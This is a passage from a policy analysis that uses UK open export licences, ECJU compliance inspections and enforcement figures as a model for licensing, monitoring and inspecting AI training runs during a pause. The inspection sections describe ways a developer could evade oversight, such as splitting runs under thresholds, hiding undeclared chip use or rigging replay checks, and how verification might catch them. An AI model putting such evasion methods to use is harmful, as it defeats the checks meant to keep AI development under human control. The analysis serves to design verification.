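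Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British pressure group, argues in *Open?* that the government could collect and publish the figures but has chosen not to. To estimate what is missing, CAAT compares two sets of official statistics for 2010 to 2019. The government issued individual licences for permanent military exports worth £40.7 billion, while British companies signed military export contracts worth £85.9 billion. CAAT attributes most of the gap to open licences and concludes that they probably cover the majority of licensed arms exports.

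The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is rough. The contract figures include military services, some of which may need no export licence. CAAT acknowledges that companies often sign contracts and obtain licences in different years, but reasonably replies that this cannot explain such a large gap over a decade. Exporters also often ship less than their individual licences allow, which skews the comparison in the other direction. CAAT's figures cover military goods, so they are weak evidence about dual-use OGELs.

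Parliament's arms export committees made a similar complaint in October 2022. They asked for quarterly data on the equipment, quantities, exporters and destinations, and pointed out that companies already record this information. Ministers replied in the UK government's *First Joint Report of the Committees on Arms Export Controls Session 2022-23* (2023) that they had to weigh transparency against the burden on exporters. They said that users of open licences already reported annually, that inspectors checked these reports, and that the ECJU's systems could not collect exact equipment and quantities for OIELs. They hoped that the new LITE system would exchange better data with customs.

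The technical explanation is probably true, but it is a weak defence, because the government itself designed a return that records the number of shipments but not their size, and more than a decade later it is still looking for a way to publish useful figures. The argument about burden is weaker still, since Article 29 already requires exporters to record quantities. Commercial confidentiality is a better reason for withholding some details, but it hardly prevents the government from publishing totals.

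This failure would matter more for AI training, because without totals officials could not judge the combined risk of many lawful training runs. The other parties to a pause also could not see whether a government was using its general authorisation to let its own companies carry on as before. Officials would therefore need to decide the format of the reports, and which totals to publish, before any developer registers.

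### What AI laws already require

Several laws already oblige AI developers to tell governments about their largest models.

| Law | Main compute threshold | What the authority receives |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of the company learning that it will |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Reports of serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from the largest companies' internal use of their models |
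| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and a statement from large developers that covers their ownership |

The EU's duty comes closest to requiring notice of a training run. It has applied since August 2025 to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the threshold, even if the run is unfinished. Companies generally plan their computing before they start a large run, so they will often know this early. They must also keep technical documentation covering the training process, the data and the compute used, and supply it to the EU's AI Office on request.

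California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Any developer that releases a new frontier model must also publish a report. A developer that redacts these documents must keep the full versions for five years. The law doesn't require notice before training. New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to SB 53, with effect from 1 January 2027. Like an OGEL registration, the RAISE Act's ownership statement identifies the company without describing any particular training run.

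A more direct precedent is a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in September 2024, which never took effect. It would have required companies to report every quarter on any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP that they were conducting or planned to start within six months. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order on which the proposal was based. The proposal still shows that officials have considered requiring companies to report training runs in advance without requiring them to get approval.

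None of these laws would help much in policing a permitted class during a pause. Their thresholds are 100 to 1,000 times the ceiling in the specimen class, so they would mostly cover runs that the pause already prohibited. They would still apply to companies that maintain or use existing frontier models, and those companies could reuse some of the same staff and paperwork. But smaller developers, who would do much of the lawful training, currently have no comparable duty.

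### What a developer would declare

No published scheme sets out a registration form for a general training authorisation, so this proposal is modelled on export licensing. The developer would give its legal name and owners, the address of every site where it trains models or keeps records, and the name of a senior officer responsible for compliance. It would list its chips by type, quantity and serial number, including any it rents, and name their supplier. It would also describe the kinds of training run it expects to do over the next year and their approximate total compute.

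The chip list goes well beyond what an OGEL user declares, and it is probably the most valuable part. It gives inspectors an upper limit on how much computing the developer could have done on the declared chips. If a developer has 160 H100s and its logs account for 90% of the computing they could have performed in a year, the remaining 10% leaves little room for a large hidden run on those chips. If the logs account for only 30%, inspectors would have to ask about the other 70%. The list would miss any chips the developer doesn't declare, so officials would need to check it against sales records and cloud providers' accounts.

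The forecast of planned runs should not bind the developer, because research plans change weekly. It should help officials decide where to send inspectors. For example, they would have reason to inspect a company that forecasts training weather models and then buys 5,000 extra chips.

### What a developer would keep

Most of the records in Article 29 have a natural counterpart in training.

| Export record | Training record |
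|---|---|
| Description of the act | Whether the run trains a new model or adapts an old one, and why it falls within the class |
| Description of the item | Fingerprints of the starting model, the code and the dataset, with a list of data sources |
| Dates | Start, finish and every interruption |
| Quantity | Total FLOP, with usage logs for each chip |
| Exporter's name and address | The developer, the facility and the person who approved the run |
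| Recipient and end-user | Everyone who has had access to the model's parameters, and what they used it for |
| Further information required by the licence | Copies of the model saved during training (checkpoints), and the results of each official test |

Storage would not be a serious obstacle. For the earlier example of a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text, the whole record would take up about nine terabytes, which fits on a single large hard disk. A checkpoint from which training can resume typically needs about 14 bytes per parameter, or roughly 100 gigabytes for this model. Ten checkpoints, one for each official test, come to about a terabyte. The training text, at four bytes per token, takes up the other eight terabytes.

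Security is a harder problem, because a checkpoint is a working model and the code may be the developer's most valuable secret. The developer should therefore keep the files and send the authority only their fingerprints. If it sent a fingerprint of its logs every day, an inspector could tell whether it had changed them later. The logs could still be false when written, but a dishonest developer would have to invent a consistent story during the run, which is much harder than inventing one afterwards.

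The retention period should also start later for models than it does for exports. A shipment is over once the goods arrive, so counting four years from the year of export makes sense. But a trained model remains usable indefinitely, and someone may discover only years later that it can do something dangerous. The period should therefore begin when the developer deletes its last working copy, leaving only the sealed copy for inspectors. Until then, the developer should keep the records.

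### One registration or notice of every run

Under the pure OGEL model, a developer would register once, and officials would learn about particular runs only when they inspected. This is cheap to administer and protects commercial secrets. It suits work in which a developer starts dozens of small runs a week and abandons most of them. But inspectors would start from the developer's own list of runs and have no independent way to notice a missing one. The override in clause 7 of the specimen class would also be nearly useless.

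At the other extreme, the draft international agreement requires a report on each run in its monitored band and approval before the run begins. A middle course would be to require notice but not approval. The developer would file a short electronic form and could then start immediately. The form would list the planned compute, the domain, the facility, the expected dates and the fingerprints of the starting model, code and data.

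The main objection to requiring notice of each run is the number of notices. If notice began at 10²² FLOP, the bottom of the draft agreement's monitored band, a developer with 1,600 H100s could complete up to 5,200 notifiable runs a year. Three such developers could file more notices than the ECJU received SIEL applications in 2025. Officials could not read them all, and if they tried, developers would soon be waiting for replies.

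Officials wouldn't need to read every notice. Software can generate the notice when a run starts, and the authority's software can check that the planned compute is below the ceiling, that the starting model is on the list, and that the developer's runs don't add up to more compute than its chips could perform. Officials would look at the notices that fail a check and inspect some of the others. The UK is already moving in this direction with goods. An exporter still registers once, but now also enters its licence reference on the customs declaration for each shipment, without needing further approval to use the licence.

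A developer who had filed a notice might argue that officials knew about the run and did not object, and officials under political pressure might start to treat silence as approval. The authorisation should therefore state plainly that filing a notice does not make a run lawful. Developers might also file notices for runs they never start, much as companies register for licences they never use, so each notice should lapse if the run has not begun within, say, two weeks.

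On balance, the better design is to register each developer once and require automatic notice of every run above 10²² FLOP. Developers would keep their own logs of smaller runs and report the number of runs and their total compute each month. Without those totals, a developer could split a large project into runs just under the threshold and report none of them.

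## Inspecting the users

Customs officers can check many individual licences at the border, because those licences state a quantity and a value. An open licence usually states neither, and technology sent by email doesn't pass through customs. The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) therefore sends its own inspectors to examine users' records. Its *Compliance visits explained* (2018) describes the process, and later annual reports describe the same basic procedure.

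### A visit to the camera maker

Suppose the firm in Leeds has registered for the June 2026 OGEL and now ships thermal cameras to several Korean factories. The ECJU assigns it an inspector, who should get in touch within a month to arrange a call of two hours or more, known as first contact. On the call, the inspector makes sure the firm understands its licence terms. According to the UK Government, the ECJU made 33 first contacts in 2025. Exporters made 1,192 new OGEL registrations that year. One company may register several times, but many newcomers probably still start exporting without such a call.

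Inspectors decide when to visit a firm based on risk, which they judge mainly by how heavily the firm uses its licences, how many it holds, its past record, and the goods and destinations involved. They don't normally visit before a firm has used its licence. The UK Government's *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2022* gave a target of carrying out the first inspection within six months of first use, but the *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024* (2025) has no deadline.

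The firm and the inspector usually agree the date of a visit six to eight weeks ahead, although an inspector already in the area may occasionally come at shorter notice. If the firm cancels within ten working days of the visit, the ECJU may take action against it. The firm also has to return a questionnaire before the visit, covering who is responsible for compliance, who decides which control entry applies to each product, how staff check customers, and who does this work when the usual person is on leave.

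On the day of the inspection, the firm hands over a list of everything it exported under its licences in at least the previous 12 months. The inspector picks a sample of shipments for each licence, without telling the firm beforehand which ones, and asks for the paperwork. The inspector checks that each shipment's goods and destination match the licence and that the firm obtained any document the licence requires. If the licence requires an undertaking from the customer, for example, the firm must produce a signed original on headed paper that was valid on the day of export.

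The visit ends with a meeting where the inspector explains the findings. The Export Control Joint Unit wants a director or senior manager to attend at least this part, because that person is legally responsible for compliance. The firm then receives a letter with action points. Any breach the inspector has found must be reported to HMRC, and the firm may receive a warning letter or eventually have its licence suspended.

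Exporters seem to respect the process. Andrew Kinniburgh of Make UK Defence, a trade association, told MPs in the Committees on Arms Export Controls' *Oral evidence* (2021) that the association's members who had received visits found them thorough and fair. One member compared its visit to a school inspection.

### Grades and results

Inspectors give one of four grades, using criteria agreed with HMRC:

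- **Compliant:** all the documents are in order.
- **Generally compliant:** there are minor errors, such as a typing mistake in a customer's undertaking.
- **Not fully compliant:** the exporter has repeated minor errors, made a substantive error in one of several shipments, or quoted the wrong licence when it held another that allowed the export.
- **Non-compliant:** there are significant errors, such as sending goods or using destinations that the licence doesn't permit, or exporting before obtaining a required approval.

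The ECJU carried out 244 checks in 2023, 270 in 2024 and 383 in 2025. The UK Government publishes the grades separately for first inspections, routine inspections and repeat visits to sites that previously failed.

| Type and year | Compliant | Generally compliant | Not fully compliant | Non-compliant | Number graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2023 | 36% | 34% | 15% | 15% | 47 |
| First, 2024 | 29% | 25% | 24% | 22% | 51 |
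| First, 2025 | 33% | 22% | 21% | 24% | 78 |
| Routine, 2023 | 33% | 30% | 16% | 22% | 161 |
| Routine, 2024 | 31% | 20% | 28% | 20% | 166 |
| Routine, 2025 | 37% | 27% | 19% | 18% | 224 |
| Repeat, 2023 | 75% | 17% | 6% | 3% | 36 |
| Repeat, 2024 | 66% | 11% | 11% | 11% | 44 |
| Repeat, 2025 | 63% | 15% | 13% | 8% | 60 |

The grades for 2025 add up to 362, so 21 of that year's checks have no published result. The same is true of nine checks in 2024.

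Non-compliance at first inspections rose from 15% (7 of 47 sites) to 24% (19 of 78) in two years, but this could easily be chance. The difference between first and repeat inspections is more convincing. Every site that receives a repeat visit has already failed once, and in 2025 only 5 of the 60 failed again. The UK government offered similar figures in its 2023 reply to Parliament as proof that inspections work. Some of the improvement is surely real, since the inspector has told the firm exactly what to fix. But the firm also knows that an inspector will return within six to eight months, so it may have its records in better order that day than usual.

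Five kinds of breach accounted for the non-compliant grades in 2025:

- The exporter had no valid undertaking from the customer.
- The destination was not permitted.
- The goods were not permitted.
- The exporter lacked a valid approval from the Ministry of Defence.
- No valid export licence was in place.

The government doesn't say how common each was. This omission matters because a missing undertaking for a harmless sale gets the same grade as a shipment to a forbidden country. The figures therefore show how often inspectors find significant errors, but they are little help in estimating how often dangerous goods reach the wrong people.

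### Why these are not failure rates for OGEL users

The 18% figure doesn't measure the share of OGEL users who break the rules, because the checks also cover holders of OIELs, brokering licences and individual licences for electronic transfers, and the government doesn't separate the results by licence. The ECJU also chooses sites where it expects problems, giving priority to new exporters, firms with a poor record, firms that HMRC or Border Force has concerns about, and sites that have gone years without a visit.

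Ministers told Parliament in January 2023 that they expected this targeting to push the failure rate up, and the UK Government repeated the prediction that July in its report for 2022. But the non-compliant share at routine inspections was 20% in 2022, 22% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 18% in 2025. Exporters may have improved as the targeting became sharper, or the targeting may be little better than chance at finding offenders. An outsider can't tell which, because the ECJU publishes no results from a random sample of users for comparison.

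An authority inspecting AI developers could avoid this problem with little extra effort by choosing, say, a fifth of its visits at random and publishing those results separately. It could then estimate how often ordinary users break the terms and test whether its targeting works.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction. An inspector checks only paperwork, and only for some of a firm's shipments, so some sites with a good grade will have undetected breaches.

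### What an inspector cannot judge

The main weakness of these inspections is that the Export Control Joint Unit's inspectors are not technical officers, the specialists who assess what a product can do. Inspectors may notice that an item looks as if it needs a licence, but they cannot rule on which control entry applies to it. The unit leaves that responsibility with the exporter.

Under the June 2026 OGEL, a thermal camera that falls within entry 6A003b may go to the United States but not to South Korea. Suppose the firm has wrongly classified its camera under a different entry. The shipping documents, the licence and the destination would all agree, and the inspector could reasonably grade the firm compliant. To find the error, an engineer would have to assess the camera's specifications.

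Inspectors have even less evidence to check when a firm transfers technology. Under the same guidance, the firm may keep summaries of its electronic transfers instead of the original emails, so an inspector may see only the firm's own account of what it sent.

### Parliament's criticism and what followed

The Committees on Arms Export Controls' *Developments in UK Strategic Export Controls* (2022) criticised both the number of inspectors and their expertise. The Committees were four House of Commons committees that examined arms exports together. Part of their evidence came from Nick Radiven of Prospect, a trade union that represents ECJU staff, who said in May 2021 that there were only nine compliance officers, two of them still in training. Technical officers had sometimes accompanied inspectors to answer questions about products, but by then they did so less often, mainly because there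 were too few of them. The unit that supplied them had 13 posts, three of them vacant, and recruits with engineering backgrounds tended to leave quickly.

The Committees also quoted Kinniburgh, who said that a lack of technical knowledge was causing problems in how officials read licence applications, but who had only praise for the inspections. The evidence about inspections therefore comes largely from Radiven. It is still persuasive, because the ECJU's own guidance confirms that inspectors cannot settle technical questions.

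The Committees were also worried about firms that failed repeat visits, whose share had risen from 9% in 2018 to 14% in 2019. They asked for more technical experts on visits, more detail about why firms failed, and annual staffing figures.

In January 2023 the UK government replied that it had five trained inspectors and was recruiting three more. It said technical experts had found it hard to contribute to online inspections during the pandemic and would return to visits "where beneficial". It declined to identify firms that had failed, citing confidentiality and data protection.

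According to the UK Government's *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2023*, the team of eight began 2023 with four vacancies and filled three of them. Experienced inspectors then had to train the new ones, and the number of checks fell from 519 in 2021 to 377 in 2022 and 244 in 2023. The newer inspectors finished training in 2025, when checks rose by 41%, but the total that year was still about a quarter below that of 2021.

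Repeat visits have gone better than the Committees feared, with the share of failures staying between 3% and 11% since 2022. The annual reports now list the five kinds of breach. The number of technical staff has also grown. *Export Controls* (Ghani, 2024), a minister's written answer to Parliament, put the technical unit at 19.6 full-time equivalents. But those staff mainly assess licence applications, and the government hasn't published how often they join inspections. Its latest annual report doesn't give the number of inspectors either.

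The Committees no longer exist. They often struggled to gather the eight MPs they needed to take evidence, so in January 2024 their work passed to the Business and Trade Committee, as the Business and Trade, Foreign Affairs and International Development Committees' *Scrutiny of Strategic Export Controls* (2024) explains. The same document also records that ministers promised updates on the ECJU's reform programme, then withdrew the promise because the programme had closed before they made it. The Business and Trade Committee has since been examining whether Parliament has enough information to hold ministers to account.

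A small AI inspectorate would be fragile. Losing four people cut export inspections severely for two years, and a training authorisation would depend on specialists who are much harder to recruit than export inspectors.

### How much a sample can catch

Suppose a developer completes 200 training runs in a year under a general training authorisation, and an inspector picks 20 of them at random. If one run broke the terms, the inspector has a 10% chance of picking it.

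If five runs broke the terms, the inspector has a better chance of finding at least one. The first bad run escapes the sample with probability 180/200. If it does, the second escapes with probability 179/199, and so on. The chance that all five escape is

180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 × 176/196 ≈ 0.59,

so the chance of finding at least one is about 41%. The general formula is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

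where N is the number of runs, K is the number that broke the terms, n is the size of the sample, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

| Runs sampled out of 200 | Chance of finding a single bad run | Chance of finding at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 41% |
| 50 | 25% | 77% |
| 100 | 50% | 97% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% |

Sampling works well against repeated failures. A firm that regularly forgets to obtain undertakings will have many faulty shipments, so even a small sample will probably include one. But sampling is likely to miss a single deliberate breach, which is the greatest danger to a pause. An inspector can improve the odds by choosing suspicious training runs instead of random ones, but a careful cheat will try to make the bad run look ordinary.

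The figures in the table are also correct only if an inspector who looks at a bad run always recognises it. If the inspector recognises four out of five, then with a sample of 20 the chance of catching a single bad run falls to 8%, and the chance of catching at least one of five falls to 34%.

If inspectors check every run instead of a sample, the chance of catching a single bad run rises to 80% in this example, and only better tests can raise it further. Checking every run also produces more false alarms. If the tests wrongly flag 2% of lawful runs, inspectors will have to look into about four lawful runs a year at this one developer. That seems a small burden, and software could do most of the first check.

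Neither method can catch a run that is missing from the developer's list. An export inspector has the same problem with an unrecorded email, but an AI inspector can also check how chips were used, because every training run needs them.

### What an AI inspector would need to see

An inspector who read only a developer's paperwork would be in the same position as the inspector who cannot classify the camera. The declared compute, starting model and data could agree with one another and still be false, so the inspector needs evidence from the chips and the model itself.

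#### The chips

Inspectors would start by counting the chips and comparing their serial numbers with the developer's registration. They would then need a record of what the chips had been doing. Shavit proposed a way to keep one in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on verifying limits on large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters held in its memory, which an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would have to show which declared run had produced each snapshot.

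This lets inspectors sample the hardware instead of the developer's list. Suppose a developer with 1,600 chips uses 160 of them for an undeclared run. If an inspector picks 20 chips at random and retrieves their snapshots from that period, there is about an 88% chance that at least one of them took part. A larger hidden run uses more chips at once, so it is easier to find. A developer could still use chips that inspectors don't know about, so inspectors would also need the sales records and cloud accounts discussed earlier.

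*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate ways for states to check on each other's AI work. Some use security features inside the chips, others use monitoring devices attached to them, and the rest rely on people, for example through whistleblower protection. A cheat would have to defeat several methods at once. However, much of the technology still had to be built or tested against determined attackers, and the study concerns projects that use thousands of advanced chips. Methods designed for huge data centres may miss a 160-chip run at the ceiling of the specimen class, or may cost too much to install at every small site.

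Whistleblowers are probably the best safeguard available immediately. A run on 160 chips is easy to hide from satellites, but the engineers who set it up would probably know about it. An authority could offer them rewards and legal protection without waiting for new chips to be designed.

#### The model

Inspectors can repeat a short stretch of a run from a saved copy and compare the result with the next saved copy. This takes little compute for runs in the specimen class. Repeating 1% of a run at the ceiling takes 10²¹ FLOP, or about 17 hours on 16 H100 chips. Repeating 1% of all 200 runs would take those chips 20 weeks, even if every run had reached the ceiling. The authority could therefore use two or three servers to check every run at a busy developer.

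The inspectors should choose the stretches at random and use equipment they control, since a dishonest developer could program its own machines to report a match. Even then, different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the results match only approximately, and a developer might hide small changes within the margin. A developer could also train honestly for 99% of the run and cheat in the remaining 1%, which a single random check would probably miss. The inspectors would therefore also need to sample the data and test the finished model.

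Inspecting training runs would expose much more than an export inspection does. The Export Control Joint Unit assures exporters that the documents its inspectors review contain no controlled information. An inspector of a training run would handle the model, the code and the data. Inspectors would need security vetting, and should work at the developer's site and take away only their results.

#### Notice and grading

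The UK's usual six to eight weeks' notice would be far too long, because 160 chips could finish six to eight runs at the ceiling in that time. Exporters need notice partly to gather papers and people, but a developer's logs and saved copies should be ready at any time. A day's notice seems enough for a routine visit, and some visits should be unannounced.

The grades would also have to be stricter. An exporter that makes a substantive error in one of several shipments can still be graded "not fully compliant", one step above failure. That is reasonable for bearings, but a single training run that exceeds the ceiling could defeat the purpose of a pause. An authority should grade record-keeping separately and fail any developer that carries out a run outside the permitted class, however good its other records are.

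Before the British government publishes a new OGEL, ECJU inspectors comment on whether its terms are clear and achievable. AI inspectors should do the same for a training class and say which clauses they could not check. They would probably object to the specimen class's rule against deliberately including output from unlisted models, because they could find the output but would struggle to prove that the developer included it deliberately.

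### Who could inspect

The obvious candidates are government inspectors, international inspectors and private auditors. Each has a different weakness.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should measure.

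These audits would help a training authorisation mainly by creating a profession of AI auditors. Internal controls are a company's own procedures, so checking them resembles the questionnaire in an ECJU visit more than the examination of shipments. An auditor could find excellent procedures at a company that had just trained a model outside the permitted class. The agreement is also voluntary and covers six large companies, while many users of a permitted class would be much smaller.

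*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a more demanding form of inspection, in which outside experts use deep access to confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. It defines four levels of assurance, from an audit over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. A routine ECJU visit belongs near the bottom of this scale, but a pause would need something close to the top, at least for developers with enough chips to do serious harm, because officials could not assume that every developer was honest.

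The usual objection to private auditors is that the company being audited chooses and pays them, so they know it can replace them for being too strict. ECJU inspectors don't have this problem, because the government employs them and exporters pay nothing for a visit. A training authority could get much of the same independence by choosing the auditor for each inspection and paying them from a fee charged to all registered developers.

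Government inspectors are independent of the companies but not of their own government, which may want its developers to succeed. The draft agreement pairs American and Chinese inspectors, which would reassure both sides but also give each country's inspector regular access to the other country's code. For a general authorisation, foreign inspectors could instead choose which runs and chips to check, watch the tests and see whether the results matched, so they would rarely need to read the code.

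The best arrangement would probably have private auditors do the technical work, government inspectors choose the targets and decide the grades, and foreign observers confirm that the selection was fair. AI models could help read logs and code, as long as nobody used a developer's own model to inspect that developer.

Inspections would require a fairly small staff. If 100 developers each received four visits a year, and each visit occupied two inspectors for a week, the work would take 800 inspector-weeks. At 40 working weeks a year, that is 20 inspectors, plus technical support. This is more than twice the size of the ECJU's inspection team but tiny by the standards of the AI industry. The difficulty would be recruiting 20 people with the right skills, because the companies they inspect could pay them several times as much.

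## Warning, suspending and revoking, and how often it happens

An exporter that fails an inspection normally keeps its licence. It gets a warning letter and several months to improve, and the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) suspends the licence only if the exporter fails again. From 2023 to 2025 the ECJU carried out 897 checks and suspended three exporters.

### The sequence after a failed inspection

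Suppose the camera maker in Leeds uses the June 2026 OGEL to send a thermal camera to Malaysia, which is not a permitted destination. The Export Control Joint Unit classes this as a significant error. The inspector writes to the managing director, or whoever else is legally responsible for compliance, to explain what went wrong and what the firm must do about it. The director must reply by a stated date, describe the firm's new procedures and give a personal assurance. The inspector also informs HMRC and advises the firm to make a voluntary disclosure.

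The firm may keep using the OGEL in the meantime. An inspector usually returns after six to eight months. If the firm has broken the terms of the same licence again, the ECJU suspends its right to use that licence for three months. If an inspection after the suspension finds the firm still in breach, the ECJU revokes the right.

An exporter can also lose a licence by ignoring the ECJU. If an inspector repeatedly fails to reach a firm, the ECJU sends a warning letter by recorded post. If the firm still doesn't reply, the ECJU suspends the licence and eventually revokes it, even if it has found no misuse.

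Suspension applies to only one licence, so the camera maker could still use any other OGEL whose terms it met. The firm could also apply for a SIEL for each Korean customer, with a median wait of about 20 working days. The ECJU mentions this option only for exporters whose licence it has revoked, but it would be odd if suspended exporters had fewer options. Suspension would therefore slow the firm's sales more than it would reduce them, and officials would go back to reviewing them one at a time.

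Ministers also have general powers to suspend or revoke a licence without first going through the sequence of letters and visits. They could do so after a single grave breach. They have also suspended licences when a war made exports to one country too risky, regardless of the exporter's conduct.

### How many exporters lose a licence

The annual reports give the following figures.

| Year | Checks | Warning letters | Suspensions | Repeat inspections graded non-compliant |
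|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 519 | 81 | 5 | 14% (no count published) |
| 2022 | 377 | 54 | 1 | 9 |
| 2023 | 244 | 42 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 270 | 41 | 0 | 5 |
| 2025 | 383 | 66 | 2 | 5 |

From 2023 to 2025 the ECJU sent 149 warning letters, about one for every six checks, and suspended one licence for every 50 letters. Over the full period from 2021 to 2025, there were nine suspensions in 1,793 checks, and one suspension for every 32 letters. The UK government reported five of the nine for 2021, but nine is too few to show that the ECJU has become more lenient since.

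The figure for 2024 is slightly uncertain. The UK Government put zero in its table for that year but wrote underneath that one exporter had a licence suspended. That sentence is probably left over from the previous year's report, because it appears there word for word and the UK Government repeated the zero a year later.

Like the inspection grades, these figures cover several kinds of licence, so they don't show how many of the suspended exporters were using an OGEL. The UK government's *Strategic export controls* statistics are better because they count suspensions for each general licence separately and leave out OIELs. From 2008 to 2017 they record 24 suspensions, with none in the first two years and seven in the last. Exporters made about 14,400 new registrations in the same decade, or about 600 for each suspension.

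Two broad licences for military goods account for 13 of the 24 suspensions. Only five suspensions concerned dual-use items, two of them under EU001, the EU authorisation for exports to close allies. Two more concerned a licence for brokers supplying anti-piracy guards at sea. The rate per active user was probably higher than one in 600, because many companies register for licences they never use. But one company may hold several registrations and lose more than one at once, so fewer than 24 exporters may have been involved.

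The same statistics include about 200 deregistrations over the decade but don't give the reasons. Most were probably companies that no longer needed the licence. Some may have left after a bad inspection, since the ECJU advises exporters to surrender licences that don't cover their goods. A firm that takes this advice gives up its permission but isn't counted as suspended. The statistics also don't list revocations separately, so nobody outside government can tell how often the ECJU revokes a user's rights.

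### Why more exporters fail twice than lose a licence

From 2023 to 2025, eleven repeat inspections ended in a non-compliant grade, but the ECJU suspended only three exporters. On a simple reading of its guidance, a second failure should lead to suspension.

One likely reason is that the second failure must concern the same licence. The published grades apply to sites, and a large exporter may hold many licences at one. If it corrects the fault that prompted the letter but makes a different mistake under another licence, it fails the repeat inspection without meeting the condition for suspension. Other exporters may have surrendered the licence before the ECJU could suspend it.

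Timing could explain a few cases, because a firm that fails in December may lose its licence the following year. But such delays should roughly cancel out over a longer period, and from 2022 to 2025 there were still 20 failed repeat inspections and only four suspensions.

The remaining possible explanation is that officials use discretion. The ECJU says the licence "will be suspended", but this is guidance, not law, and an official may well hesitate to stop a company's exports over a missing signature. The government has published nothing that would show how much each explanation contributes. The same-licence rule probably accounts for a good part of the gap, but discretion very likely plays some part too.

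### What the low number means

The most reassuring explanation is that most breaches are clerical and exporters correct them once told. The evidence that exporters correct them is fairly good. Of the 140 repeat inspections graded from 2023 to 2025, 129 were graded better than non-compliant. The evidence that most breaches are clerical is much weaker, because a missing undertaking and a shipment to a forbidden country receive the same grade.

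Another possible explanation for the low number of suspensions is that enforcement is lenient. The ordinary procedure is lenient, since an exporter's first breach brings only a letter, however serious the breach was. It is harder to say whether officials are also lenient in applying it. Inspectors gave 156 non-compliant grades in the three years and sent 149 letters, so they rarely let a bad grade pass without one. If they had suspended a licence after every failed repeat inspection, there would have been 11 suspensions, which is still only about one for every 14 letters. The rule that an exporter must fail twice therefore explains more of the low number than any leniency in applying it.

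The same rule also makes hidden misuse harder to punish. On the earlier figures, an inspector who samples 20 shipments out of 200 has a 41% chance of finding at least one of five bad ones. If the firm keeps offending at the same rate and the next inspector also samples at random, the chance that both find something is 0.41 × 0.41, or about 17%. For a firm with one bad shipment in each period, it is 10% × 10%, or 1%. Real inspectors do better on a repeat visit because they know what to look for, but a careful offender can still escape suspension if one of the two inspections finds nothing.

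Serious misuse could therefore be going undetected. The suspension figures don't show whether it is, because they would be low whether offenders were rare or hard to catch. The Business and Trade Committee cited a report by MPs which similarly complained that there was too little data on compliance and enforcement to tell easily whether law-breaking was confined to a few companies. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, Richard Las, an HMRC official, said that HMRC carried out about 800 assessments of credible intelligence in one year. It issued 19 settlements and 64 warning letters in the same year. Some of the other leads were presumably false and others impossible to prove, but he didn't say how many.

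The record supports only the claim that exporters who receive a warning usually pass the next inspection. It does not establish that only one user in several hundred breaks the rules, and that figure is not a reason to expect AI developers to behave well under a general authorisation.

### Fines, seizures and prosecutions

The ECJU can take away a permission, while HMRC deals with breaches as possible crimes. For less serious cases, HMRC may send its own warning letter. If a case is strong enough to refer to prosecutors, HMRC may instead offer a compound settlement, in which the exporter pays a sum to avoid referral. If the exporter declines, HMRC refers the case.

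| Year | Settlement offers | Total | Seizures | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12 | £226,701 | 202 | 0 |
| 2022 | 22 | £6,900,587 | 177 | 1 |
| 2023 | 9 | £2,276,391 | 266 | 0 |
| 2024 | 14 | £5,069,157 | 199 or 233 | 1 |
| 2025 | 4 | £4,294,410 | 172 | 0 |

The 2025 figures exclude breaches of sanctions, which earlier figures include, so this change in counting may explain some or all of the fall that year. The government's two most recent annual reports give different totals for seizures in 2024.

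In 2025 the average settlement was just over £1 million. HMRC and Border Force also stopped unlisted goods in 77 cases because someone might use them for weapons or in an embargoed country's armed forces. Ten criminal investigations were under way during the year. Prosecutors decided to bring charges in two cases, and four cases were awaiting trial.

Little of this is clearly misuse of general licences. The UK Government describes all four settlements in 2025 as concerning unlicensed exports, and the seizures involved goods that exporters presented at the border in breach of licensing rules or embargoes. But an exporter that relies on an OGEL for a destination the licence doesn't cover has, in effect, exported without a licence, and the government doesn't say whether this happened in any of the four cases.

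Some exporters have paid settlements for breaking licence conditions. The UK government's *NTE 2022/01* (2022) lists one of £1,000 in August 2021 and another of £7,000 a month later, both for military goods, but does not list the kind of licence the exporters held. Airbus's £6.4 million settlement, mostly for poor records under OGELs, was larger than all four settlements of 2025 combined. A settlement that large probably deters a large exporter more than losing one licence for three months.

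Court fines have been much smaller. In 2018 a court fined VWR International £7,039 on four counts of exporting controlled chemicals, including sodium sulphide, to countries including Pakistan. In 2022 the company was fined £660 plus costs, after a reduction for an early guilty plea, in a case involving four kilograms of hydrated sodium sulphide, again for Pakistan. In 2024 EDM Limited received an £80,000 penalty for sending military training equipment to Qatar. Fines of this size would make no difference to a company that spends billions on computing. The heaviest sentence since 2018 was two and a half years in prison, for a man who sent fighter jet parts to Iran through Malaysia and Dubai.

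### The EU's lower threshold

The European Union gives its national authorities more freedom to act early. Under Regulation (EU) 2021/821, an authority may bar an exporter from using a general authorisation if it has a reasonable suspicion about the exporter's ability to comply with the authorisation or with export control law. It doesn't have to prove a breach or give a warning first. Because the test is ability to comply, an authority could in principle act on chaotic internal controls before any goods had been diverted.

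The regulation also requires national authorities to tell one another which exporters they have barred, in case those exporters try to export through another member state. An exporter's home authority need not do this if it decides that the exporter won't try.

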